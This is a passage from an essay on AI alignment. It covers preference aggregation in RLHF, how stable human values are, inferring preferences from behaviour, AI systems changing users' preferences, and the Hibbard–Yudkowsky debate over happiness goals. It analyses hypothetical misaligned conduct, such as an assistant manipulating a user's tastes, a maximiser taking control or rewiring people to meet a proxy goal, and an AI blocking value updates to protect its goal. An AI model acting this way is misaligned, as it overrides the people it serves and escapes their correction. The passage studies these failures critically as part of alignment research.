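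The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the three raters who like P falsely claim to prefer R to Q, then Q's average drops to 40%, R's rises to 50%, and P wins with 60%. Random dictatorship, which follows the ranking of one rater drawn by lot, is one of the few rules that remove this incentive. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as its main example of a rule that raters can't manipulate. With the original five raters, random dictatorship would choose P 60% of the time and Q 40%.

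Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most say they don't want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point from the distraction and the other 20%, who are poorer, gain 20 points. Users would then gain an average of 3.2 points from seeing the information, but 80% of the comparisons would favor leaving it out. If the poorer students gained only 2 points each, users would lose an average of 0.4 points, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover average utility from such comparisons, however many there are. They also point out that catering instead to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

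Conflicting standards can have the same effect as disagreements between people. In one experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on data in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases, one trained only on helpfulness in 52.4%, and one trained on both in 25.1%. The rate fell to 13.4% with a model that learned a range of scores for each answer and ranked answers by the low end of their ranges. This model was not given the standard each rater had used. The method lowered its accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts by two percentage points.

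Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model that computes its scores from a limited set of features can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the reverse. The model is fitted to all the comparisons at once, so it may rank this pair wrongly in order to fit the others better. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

### How much does pooling cost?

To measure the damage, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) divides the average utility that users would get if the developer knew everyone's utilities exactly by the average they get after training on comparisons. A method's distortion is the worst-case value of this ratio, so a distortion of 2 means that users might get only half of what was possible.

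Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the chance that she picks answer *x* over answer *y* is

σ(β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)))

where σ is the same function as before, and a higher β means more reliable choices. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1)

When β is 1, a user who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time, and the lowest possible distortion is about 1.08. When β is 5, she picks it more than 99% of the time, but the lowest possible distortion rises to about 2.53. This minimum rises because a more reliable rater almost always picks the better answer, whether it's much better or only a little better, so her choices carry little information about how strongly she feels.

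Nash learning from human feedback reaches this lower limit. It drops the single score and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. For the empty lot, it would choose each use a third of the time. When β is large, standard RLHF has a distortion of at least about twice this limit. If developers also keep the model close to its original version, as they usually do, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

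These are worst cases, and the losses in ordinary use may be much smaller. Halpern and colleagues also report that asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can, under some assumptions, reveal enough to apply any of the usual ways of weighing people's interests. Developers could therefore fix part of the problem by collecting more information. But better information would not settle how much weight each person's interests should get, or who gets to be a rater. Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argue that social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, should guide how developers handle such disagreements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that a model trained on pooled judgements from an unrepresentative group of contractors does not pursue society's preferences at all. Developers can't avoid choosing a collective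 decision rule by keeping the existing method, since every way of training on preferences amounts to one, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out.

### Weaker conditions and bargaining

One reply is to drop Arrow's requirement that a voting rule work for every possible combination of rankings, since majority voting works for some kinds of disagreement. If people disagree about the temperature of a room, and each prefers temperatures closer to her own favourite, majority voting produces no cycles, and the middle person's favourite beats every other temperature. But majority voting can still produce cycles in other disagreements, for example when three groups are dividing a sum of money, because whatever the division, two of them can gain by taking money from the third.

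The argument's first premise is also open to doubt, because an AI that has to act doesn't need a complete ranking to do so. It could draw lots when majority preferences form a cycle, or leave things alone unless a change makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Neither policy is neutral, however. The second, for instance, favours people who already do well under the current arrangements.

Bargaining avoids interpersonal comparisons in a different way. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of people's gains over what they would get without an agreement. Suppose Ann and Ben would both get 0 without an agreement, and can agree to a lottery that gives X with probability *p* and Y otherwise. Ann's expected gain is *p* and Ben's is 0.8(1 − *p*), so the product is highest when *p* is one half. Doubling Ben's scale doubles the product for every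 *p* without changing which lottery is best, so the AI doesn't need to know whether Ben's feelings are stronger than Ann's.

Bargaining does require knowing what each person would get without an agreement. If Ben could get 0.4 on his own, the best lottery would give Y three times out of four. People with wealth or power usually have better fallbacks, so bargaining would tend to carry existing inequalities into the AI's actions. If the AI can affect what people get when they refuse, it can shift the bargain in any direction.

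### Leaving people to choose for themselves

An AI can often satisfy different people's preferences without merging them. If Ann likes tea and Ben likes coffee, it can give each of them what they like. Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, quotes a similar reply from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes that machines learn a separate model of each person's preferences. An AI that adds up everyone's utilities would respect Chinese preferences when its actions affect only Chinese people, and American ones when they affect only Americans. When its actions affect both groups and they disagree, there will be trade-offs whoever makes the decision.

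Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, calculate how much can be gained by giving different groups different answers. Suppose half of the users value one answer at 1 and another at 0, and the other half value them the opposite way. Giving everyone the same answer, or the same mix of answers, has an average value of one half, but giving each half its favourite has a value of 1. They also used people's ratings of four coffees to compare Nash learning with a method that serves different groups differently. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under their method, which means it got about 78% and 93% of the value of the best single mix for that group. Coffee is an easy case, though, because what one person drinks makes little difference to anyone else.

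People also have preferences about each other's lives, as Sen showed in 1970 with an example about a scandalous novel. In one version, there is a single copy. Carl would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Dora enjoy it. Dora would most like Carl to read it, but she would rather read it herself than have nobody read it. If Carl decides about his own reading, nobody reading it ranks above Carl reading it. If Dora decides about hers, Dora reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both prefer Carl reading it to Dora reading it, so the rankings again form a cycle.

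The AI can break this cycle, with good reason, by ignoring what Carl and Dora want each other to do. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that some people object to other people's sexuality, and that some preferences are plainly malicious. Counting such preferences could take away other people's freedom. But someone has to decide which preferences to leave out, and this is a moral decision. Russell makes such a decision when he says that your right to life outweighs a religious belief that requires killing you. Simply adding up utilities doesn't guarantee this. If you lose 1,000 points by being killed and each believer gains 1, then 1,001 believers outweigh you.

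Work on pluralistic alignment, which aims to represent people's different values without averaging them into one, raises the same question. *Position* (2026), a paper that endorses much of this work, argues that developers should prioritize a non-negotiable minimum and admit that this rules out a great many preferences people have.

### Principles that people can accept

Gabriel asks which principles people could accept as fair while continuing to disagree about how to live. He thinks searching for the one correct set of values is the wrong project, because even someone who found the true moral theory couldn't expect to convince everyone else by evidence and reason, and building it into a powerful AI would impose it on them. He considers three ways of finding such principles.

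One way to handle differing preferences is to look for principles that people already support for different reasons. A Christian might support human rights because life is sacred, and a utilitarian because rights reduce suffering. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found them converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents interpreted these words differently, so the agreement was partly verbal, and few of them came from Africa, Central Asia or South and Central America.

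The second comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel suggests that people in this situation would want AI to be safe, would reject actions that benefit nobody, and would probably want to keep some human control. More tentatively, he thinks they might insist that AI benefit the worst off.

Gabriel's third way is to let people discuss and vote on the principles. He accepts that choosing a voting rule might bring back Arrow's problem. But a decision can be legitimate without being neutral. People who lose an election usually accept the result, even though a different voting system might have let them win, because they had a say and expect to have another. If an AI could remake the world permanently, people could expect another say only if they could still change its goal.

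### Incomplete, but not meaningless

The preference goal still has some meaning without settled weights, because the weights matter only where people disagree. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, any sum of their preferences with positive weights ranks that outcome higher. If everyone alive preferred a future of free people to future C, in which ten thousand people live in a guarded enclosure, the AI could reject future C without settling the weights. People would disagree more about future B, with its permanent brain stimulation, because some would gladly accept it. The AI would also need to know whether to count the trillion digital minds in future D, who would presumably prefer to exist.

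The goal of satisfying people's preferences is incomplete until someone decides whose preferences count, which preferences to exclude, and how to weigh the rest. This gap is serious for a maximiser, which might sacrifice one group entirely because that group's weight was slightly too low. But it isn't a reason to choose the happiness goal instead, because an AI that adds up happiness also has to compare one person's happiness with another's, and giving them equal weight is a moral choice too.

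## Preferences that are unclear or change over time

An AI that served only one person would still have to find out what she prefers, even though it would not have to weigh her preferences against anyone else's. Her choices and statements may be inconsistent, and her preferences may change, sometimes because of what the AI does.

### Are human values real?

Turchin and Denkenberger's *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values* reviews the theories of 22 researchers and finds little agreement. Some theories reduce values to a few basic drives, while others describe a vast web of associations between concepts and rewards. Yet AI researchers often talk about an AI that learns "human values" as if each person had a stable set of them.

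Alexey Turchin goes further in his own writing, and argues that human values are useful descriptions of behaviour, not objects in the mind that an AI could discover. A mountain with three summits can be counted as one mountain or three, and he thinks the values we find in a person likewise depend on how finely we look. Someone who wants a cake and also wants to lose weight may do nothing, so an observer who sees only her behaviour will notice neither desire. A man may want different things when drunk and when sober, and the AI would need a reason to listen only to the sober man.

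Turchin's main evidence is that situations have a large effect on what people do. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to give a talk and arranged for them to pass a man who seemed to need help. About 63% of the students with time to spare helped him, but only 10% of those in a hurry did. Turchin also cites the psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett, who estimated that the correlation between a person's traits or past behaviour and what she does in a new situation is no higher than 0.3.

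Neither finding shows that people lack stable preferences. If a student would rather help a stranger than arrive early, but would rather arrive on time than help, he will stop on one day and hurry past on another without changing his mind. And a weak correlation between single acts is compatible with a strong one between averages. If any two of a person's acts correlate at 0.3, a standard formula from psychological testing predicts that her average over 20 occasions will correlate with her average over another 20 at

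(20 × 0.3) / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 0.9

An AI might be unable to predict whether a person will give money to a particular beggar and still know quite accurately how generous she is.

Another of Turchin's examples is the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned student volunteers to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison, and some of the guards became cruel. *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (Le Texier, 2019) used archival material and interviews with 15 participants to question the study's scientific merit. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment*, by researchers who had studied the recordings, reports that the role of guard did not by itself make people cruel, and that the experimenters had used psychological tactics. When Steve Reicher and Alex Haslam ran a mock prison for the BBC in 2002, they found no evidence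 that guards conformed naturally to their role. The Stanford study is therefore poor evidence that a role can displace a person's values. It may still show that people behave badly under pressure from an authority, but few would take such behaviour as a guide to what people want.

A more direct test is to ask people the same question several times. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details rearranged so that people would not recognise them. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average. They were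 more consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient than when each patient had several advantages.

Someone who flipped a coin every time would depart from their usual answer about 34% to 38% of the time, depending on how many sessions they completed. So these people did have views, but their views were unclear on hard cases. The true rate of inconsistency may be higher, because these 404 people were the most persistent and attentive of the 1,410 participants.

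Some kinds of preference may be more stable than others. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security and benevolence. They describe the abstract values as relatively persistent, but these values also give the least specific guidance, since two people who both value benevolence can disagree about who should get the kidney. Kanwal and Tran also point out that the way a question is worded can affect the answer. People view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent.

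Turchin is probably right that no one has a complete mental ranking of outcomes that an AI could read. But someone who can't decide between two jobs may still be sure that she doesn't want to spend her life in a guarded enclosure.

### Preferences or mistakes?

An AI that can predict exactly what a person will do in every situation may still not know what she wants. People make mistakes, so the AI has to work out which parts of her behaviour reflect her aims and which reflect errors in pursuing them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

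In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob has been playing confidently, and she stays in the game instead of folding. She may want to win his money and think her hand is better because of the odds. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think Bob has the better hand because he seems confident. Both explanations fit her decision to stay in, although the two aims are exact opposites in this hand.

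It seems that the AI could settle the matter by watching her play when she can see Bob's cards. Suppose that she always plays to win in those games. At least three explanations still fit everything she does:

| How Alice chooses | What she wants | How the AI should help |
|---|---|---|
| She does what best serves her aims | To win money | Help her win |
| She does what worst serves her aims | To lose money | Help her lose |
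| She acts from habit, whatever her aims | Nothing in particular | It makes no difference |

The second explanation is absurd, but it predicts her behaviour perfectly. To see why, write *R* for a reward function, which scores outcomes by how well they serve her aims, and *p* for a planner, the process that turns aims into behaviour. Her behaviour is then *p*(*R*). Define a reversed planner, −*p*, that treats every reward function as its negative:

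(−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*)

If we reverse her aims as well, the two minus signs cancel:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

Asking Alice what she wants doesn't help, because speech is also behaviour. If she always acted against her aims, she would tell you the opposite of what she wants.

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this measure, the reversed explanation is nearly as simple as the original, because it adds little more than two minus signs. They also argue that the explanation most of us would call reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to describe human error in detail, including how much an irrelevant number raises the price people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine.

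An AI that knew nothing about how people plan could not even rule out a bad result by acting cautiously. For any plan it chose, some reward function consistent with people's behaviour would make that plan fall short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Nobody thinks that Alice is trying to lose, and people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a reasonable choice or a likely aim. One such assumption may be that people usually choose what is better for them, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. This assumption is built into the formula that developers use in RLHF, and it would rule out the idea that Alice wants to lose. But it leads to wrong conclusions when people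 repeatedly make the same mistake. If a smoker tries to quit every January but is smoking again by February, the AI will conclude that he mostly wants to smoke.

Armstrong has also suggested treating regret as a sign that someone made a mistake. The smoker's regret would then be evidence that smoking was a mistake. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that some people might regret every choice they make, in which case their regret would reveal nothing about their preferences. The AI could also look at how a person reaches her decisions. If Alice works out the odds from her cards, she presumably wants the money, and if she studies Bob's face, she may want him to win. But to use this method on a real brain, the AI would need to know what each process in the brain represents.

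The result shows that an AI needs more than Alice's behaviour to identify her preferences, though she may still have them. Many of the assumptions it needs are easy to accept, and the difficult cases are those where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. For example, an observer may think a monk's fasting fulfils his deepest wishes, or that it is an error an AI should correct. Armstrong and Mindermann add that an AI that best served people's preferences would have reason to take control away from them whenever they were irrational. If Alice wants money but plays badly, the AI can serve her better by playing her hand itself.

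### Serving the person or changing her taste

Someone can want different things at different times even if her outlook never changes. Armstrong imagines a person who does not want to live beyond a hundred but every year wants to survive until the next. At ninety-nine, she cannot have both the death she planned and the extra year she now wants.

A powerful AI makes such conflicts harder to resolve because it can influence what people will want. Suppose Nora loves long, difficult novels. Her AI assistant can look for good ones, which raises her satisfaction to 6 out of 10. Or it can gradually get her to prefer short video clips, which are easy to supply. She would then rate her situation at 10, although with her current preferences she would rate it at 2.

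The AI's choice depends on whose judgement it uses. For the third rule in the table, suppose that her taste takes a month to change, that she still judges by her old taste during that month, and that the AI adds up her monthly scores over a year.

| Rule | Novels | Clips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora as she is now judges both futures | 6 | 2 | Novels |
| The Nora who results from each future judges it | 6 | 10 | Clips |
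| Nora judges each month as she is in that month | 72 | 112 | Clips |
| The AI may make only changes that Nora would endorse | 6 | Ruled out | Novels |

Under the monthly rule, clips are behind after one month, level after two and ahead from the third month on, so an AI that plans for a whole life would almost always find the change worthwhile.

Judging by Nora's present taste gives the answer most people would want here, but the same rule works less well earlier in her life. At twelve she may have loved clips and hated novels, and the AI would then have had no reason to help her acquire other tastes. The rule could be disastrous for a whole society. An AI built in 1700 to permanently satisfy the preferences of its time would still be enforcing many that people now find appalling.

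The endorsement rule avoids this if twelve-year-old Nora would like to become a better reader. But the AI could exploit the rule by suggesting slightly shorter novels, then short stories, then summaries and finally clips. Nora might agree to each step because she had grown used to the one before, even though she would have rejected the whole plan at the start. To prevent this, the rule would have to specify which version of Nora must agree, what she must know and how far ahead she must look.

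### Eight rules for a changing person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a mathematical model of such cases. In the usual model of an AI that acts step by step, a single reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the AI takes action *a* while the world is in state *s*, both the world and the person may change, with probabilities

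T(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

The reward for the step is R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), so different versions of the person can score the same event differently. If one plan is best according to every version she could become, the AI should presumably follow it. Otherwise the case is "normatively ambiguous", and the designers have to choose which versions count.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories and gives a score of −100 to being shown one. Exposure turns him into a believer, who gives the same material +100. If an AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, the total is −100 after the first step, zero after the second and positive from the third onward. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the change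 than it could ever be without it, an AI that uses this rule and plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

Making the AI plan less far ahead is not a reliable solution. If it plans only for the next click, it will show people clickbait, whereas planning further ahead may let it take into account that clickbait makes people trust it less.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible meanings of "aligned with this person":

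| Name | Whose scores count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores everything she objected to before |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in her preferences or make her later life miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have been at each moment without the AI | Does not aim to improve on how her preferences would have developed anyway |
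| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how her preferences develop | Often leaves the AI with nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Can favour clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version taken to be correct, such as the person if she knew more | Someone has to decide which version is correct |
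| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Often allows only inaction |

An example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the problem with initial reward. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. With the AI's encouragement he becomes one, and finds that he hates it. His initial self would want the AI to keep him a poet indefinitely, but as a poet he scores every further step at −10. So a rule that ignores Derek's later preferences can still give the AI a reason to change them.

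ParetoUD is the most cautious of Carroll and colleagues' proposals. The AI may follow a plan only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Of those plans, the AI rejects any that it could improve for one version without making it worse for another. This can still go wrong for Nora. If the Nora who loves clips would rather the AI did nothing than find novels, she can veto the novels, even though she will exist only if somebody changes the real Nora's taste.

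Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight rules either leads to undesirable influence in some case or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often they would. The comparison also assumes that the AI knows all the person's possible reward functions and how they change. A real system would have to learn these, which would add the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

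The endorsement rule is also limited by the model's reward functions, which score what happens in the world. The model therefore cannot directly express someone's wish to become less jealous, for example, or distinguish good influence from bad. The numbers can be the same for Bob's conspiracy theories as for piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, though many parents would approve of the lessons.

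Developers already use some of these rules without having chosen them. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that learn from clicks come closest to real-time reward. They say ordinary RLHF resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after the chatbot could have persuaded them.

### Sour grapes and future selves

Philosophers were discussing changed preferences long before people worried about AI causing them. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive when they adjust to what is available through a process the person neither chooses nor controls. The fox's ranking of the options has changed, which is different from getting used to a loss and feeling better. Elster doubts that satisfying such preferences is a good measure of how well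 a society treats people. If it were, a government could do as well by making people stop wanting things as by providing those things.

An AI with the preference goal could use the same trick. It could make good novels hard to find, wait until Nora lost interest and then truthfully report that she had everything she wanted.

Donald Bruckner defends some adaptive preferences in a 2009 paper. A young man who is not good enough to play professional football may come to prefer teaching, and it would be strange to discount this preference because it began with disappointment. Bruckner's test is whether the person would endorse the preference after suitable reflection. Elster accepts that people can deliberately train themselves to want what they can have.

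The argument also casts doubt on the preferences people had before any AI arrived. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work and how readily they obey or speak up for themselves. If girls in some society learn to expect little from a career, an AI that serves their present preferences will help keep their expectations low. Leaving their preferences to develop without the AI's influence might do no better.

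Endorsement is even harder when a person cannot know what she is endorsing. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses the decision to have a first child in *Transformative Experience* (2014). A woman who has never been a parent cannot fully know what it will be like for her, and becoming one may change what she cares about. She might be glad to be childless if she stays childless and glad to be a mother if she becomes one. An AI can tell her how other people fared, but not which of these preferences is right. Paul suggests that she ask herself whether she wants to discover what being a mother is like.

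Richard Pettigrew looks for a more systematic answer in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He compares a person's past, present and future selves to the members of a group, and recommends choosing by a weighted average of their values. Suppose that Nora's present self gets a weight of *w* and her later self gets the rest. Novels score 6 whatever the weights are, because she keeps her taste. Clips score

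2*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 8*w*

This is more than 6 whenever *w* is below one half. The AI therefore needs a weight, just as it did for Ann and Ben, and it has to assume that a 10 from one Nora means the same as a 10 from the other. It can also decide which later self is included in the average, which no member of an ordinary group can do.

The formula also covers an AI that is unsure whether present or later Nora has the right standard, if *w* is its confidence in present Nora's. It would then leave her alone as long as it was more than half sure that her present standard was right. But suppose it finds a gentler change, which present Nora would rate at 5.9 and later Nora at 10. The average is now 10 − 4.1*w*, which is above 6 even when *w* is 0.97, so the AI would make the change. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the general pattern, in which a maximiser can have reason to override someone's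 preferences because of a small doubt about them, provided that the new preferences are easy to satisfy and the outcome is only slightly worse by the old ones.

### Governing how preferences change

Since people's preferences will change with or without AI, Kanwal and Tran argue that developers should try to govern how AI systems affect those preferences, and not just satisfy them. They want a person's preferences to develop coherently, without manipulation and on the basis of good information, in ways that she endorses on reflection and that leave her more able to act. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends their argument to societies. It criticises developers for training systems on one fixed set of values, and for personalising assistants to what a user currently seems to want, because values and preferences change.

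These conditions would forbid the AI from secretly weaning Nora off novels, but would allow it to teach her Russian if she asked. They improve on rules based only on scores because they also cover how a change comes about. However, the conditions can conflict. The child at the piano does not endorse her lessons, and Kanwal and Tran themselves note that schools and public health campaigns deliberately shape what people want. A maximiser designed to increase endorsement would also have a reason to produce it by whatever means worked best.

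The AI would also need to know why someone's preferences had changed. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants in the kidney study used fewer features as the sessions went on, while others varied seemingly at random. If a person has reconsidered, the AI should probably follow her later view, but if she was tired that day, it should ignore the change. Participants' choices alone often do not show which has happened. The models the researchers trained to predict people's answers also made 5% to 16% more errors for participants whose answers and decision processes were unstable.

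Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Parents, teachers and friends often influence what we want, and we forgive most of it. But a friend who lends Nora the wrong book has little power over what she will want in ten years, and she can return the book. An AI that could change her taste might leave her with no wish to change it back, so it would need to get the choice right the first time.

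## How a happiness goal can be met in unintended ways

An AI that scores well when Nora is happy could raise its score by changing her face, her brain or the instrument that measures her mood, rather than what she reads. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed that superintelligent machines learn to value human happiness. By December 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with him on a public mailing list about the values of such machines. Their dispute ran on and off for years, and much of the later debate about happiness goals goes back to it.

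### Smiles, drugs and mannequins

Hibbard distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes in them. He wanted to use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that increase a numerical reward. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then use what these machines had learned to reward more complex machines, which would learn to predict people's future happiness and act to increase it.

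One problem Hibbard foresaw is that a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. If three people score 8, 7 and 3 for happiness, the average is 6, but it rises to 7.5 if the third person dies. He wanted machines to be more like a mother, who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it most.

In May 2003 Yudkowsky wrote that Euphoride, the drug in Williamson's sequel, would satisfy Hibbard's goal, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins. He argued that the AI would seem to work until it had the power to make them. Hibbard answered by email that an intelligent machine would learn a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He compared this with his own pleasure at hearing happiness in his wife's voice, which had never made him think of drugging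 her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

The comparison supports Yudkowsky's argument more than Hibbard's. Hibbard presumably cares about his wife, not just the sound of her voice. A machine whose only goal was that sound could model family life just as well, but it would promote family life only if nothing else produced the sound more efficiently.

The best-known version of the objection comes from a 2006 draft book chapter, in which Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained to recognise smiling faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley. If so, a superintelligence with the goal of producing whatever the network accepts might cover the galaxy with microscopic smileys. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the assumptions contradictory, since the AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face. Yudkowsky (2006)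 replied by email that the AI is its code, not a separate reviewer who can reject the code for doing the wrong thing. If the code accepts smileys, nothing in the AI treats them as a mistake.

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* explains how developers could train an AI to recognize smiles and end up with a rule they did not intend. Suppose the positive examples are three smiles, and the negative ones are frowns, cats, a boat and a car. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits these examples, but so does one that also accepts molecular smiley faces, which never appeared in training. There are 2^65,536 possible 256-by-256-pixel black-and-white images, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles, so an enormous number of rules would fit any realistic set of examples.

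This counting argument is not enough on its own. It applies equally to cats, yet machines have learned to recognise them because their learning methods favour some rules over others. Yudkowsky accepts this but argues that the favoured rule may not be the one the developers had in mind. The 2020 model of pleasantness ordered most test pairs correctly but rated the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than a car accident, which shows how badly a learned score can fail on an unusual case. Such failures matter more with a maximiser because it looks for whatever scores highest, including things that score highly by mistake.

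A perfect smile detector would not solve the problem either, Yudkowsky points out, because an AI with one could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. Hibbard revised his design in 2004 so that people's agreement would keep correcting the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could then mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying yes.

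In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) still rejected the claim about smileys but conceded that his AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He had already replaced signs of happiness with "long-term life satisfaction" in a 2008 paper, so the fault remained even with a much better goal.

### Asking today's people about the future

Hibbard's solution, which he sets out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, is to have people as they are now judge the futures that the AI could bring about. It works in four steps:

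1. One system learns about the world without acting in it. Many separate assistants each talk to a single person, and the system uses the record of these conversations and of people's surroundings to build a model of the world and everyone in it.
2. Another system, which can act, uses this model to predict what would follow from each action.
3. For each predicted future, it takes a simulation of each person as she is today and lets her explore that future through an interactive display with pictures and sound. She then rates her life there from 0 to 1.
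4. It averages the ratings over all the people and all the ways the future might turn out, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the action with the best result over time.

In simplified notation, the score of a future is

U(*m*, *x*, *f*) = (1/*n*) Σ E[*v*ᵢ(*x*, *f*) | *m*]

Here *m* is the record from which the AI learned its model, and *v*ᵢ(*x*, *f*) is the rating that person *i*, as she is at moment *x*, gives to future *f*. E[… | *m*] is the average of that rating over everything possible under the model, and *n* is the number of people. Hibbard calls this a three-argument function because it depends on *m*, *x* and *f*.

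The important choice is *x*. Hibbard describes and rejects a simpler design in which the people living in each future rate it, so *x* equals *f*. That design could favour operating on everyone's brain to make them content, just as judging by Nora's later taste favours the clips. With *x* set to the present, the operation can't change the people who judge it.

Hibbard also has the AI count only people who exist now, so it gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. The dead stay in the average with a score of 0, so the AI can't raise the average by killing unhappy people, a danger he had warned about in 2001. He also passes the ratings through a curve that gives more weight to improvements for people with low ratings. With a square root, for example, raising someone from 0.04 to 0.25 adds 0.3 to the total, while raising someone from 0.64 to 0.85 adds only about 0.12.

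This is close to the rule that Carroll and colleagues call initial reward, and it carries the same risk of locking in people's present values. Hibbard therefore wants the AI to relearn people's values periodically. But an AI that foresaw these updates could have a reason to protect its present goal by stopping people's values from changing.

The design has other limits, and Hibbard himself points out several of them. No computer in this universe could calculate the function exactly, and the AI would have to observe everyone closely enough to simulate them. People also see only a short stretch of each future, so the AI would favour a future that looks good on a visit, even if another would be better to live in. Ratings from such visits are still a proxy for happiness, although they are much better evidence of it than smiles.

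### From "make us smile" to "make us happy"

Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for meeting a goal as stated, but in a way that the people who set it would reject. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) recounts the start of Bostrom's best-known series of examples. A superintelligence with the goal "make us smile" paralyses our facial muscles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with those muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they instead ask it to "make us happy", it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains.

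People with paralysed faces may be miserable, so the AI has met the stated goal without achieving the programmers' purpose. The last step differs because the electrodes might make people genuinely happy. Anyone who objects to them must therefore want something besides happiness, and a committed hedonist might not object.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* shows how a general safeguard can fail in the same way. Its imagined Outcome Pump makes a stated outcome happen by resetting time whenever events go wrong. To prevent outcomes the user would regret, the device has a Regret Button and avoids almost any future in which she presses it. In the story, a flaming beam crushes the user before she can reach the button, so the safeguard is not triggered.

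These stories do not prove that every repair would fail. A storyteller who has just written a rule can always invent an exception to it, while real developers could forbid whole classes of action, such as any change to a person's body without her consent. To see how much depends on the details of the stories, it helps to write out the argument behind them:

1. The AI's goal is a proxy that leaves out some of what people want.
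2. The AI maximises this goal.
3. It can choose from a very wide range of actions, including ways of altering people.
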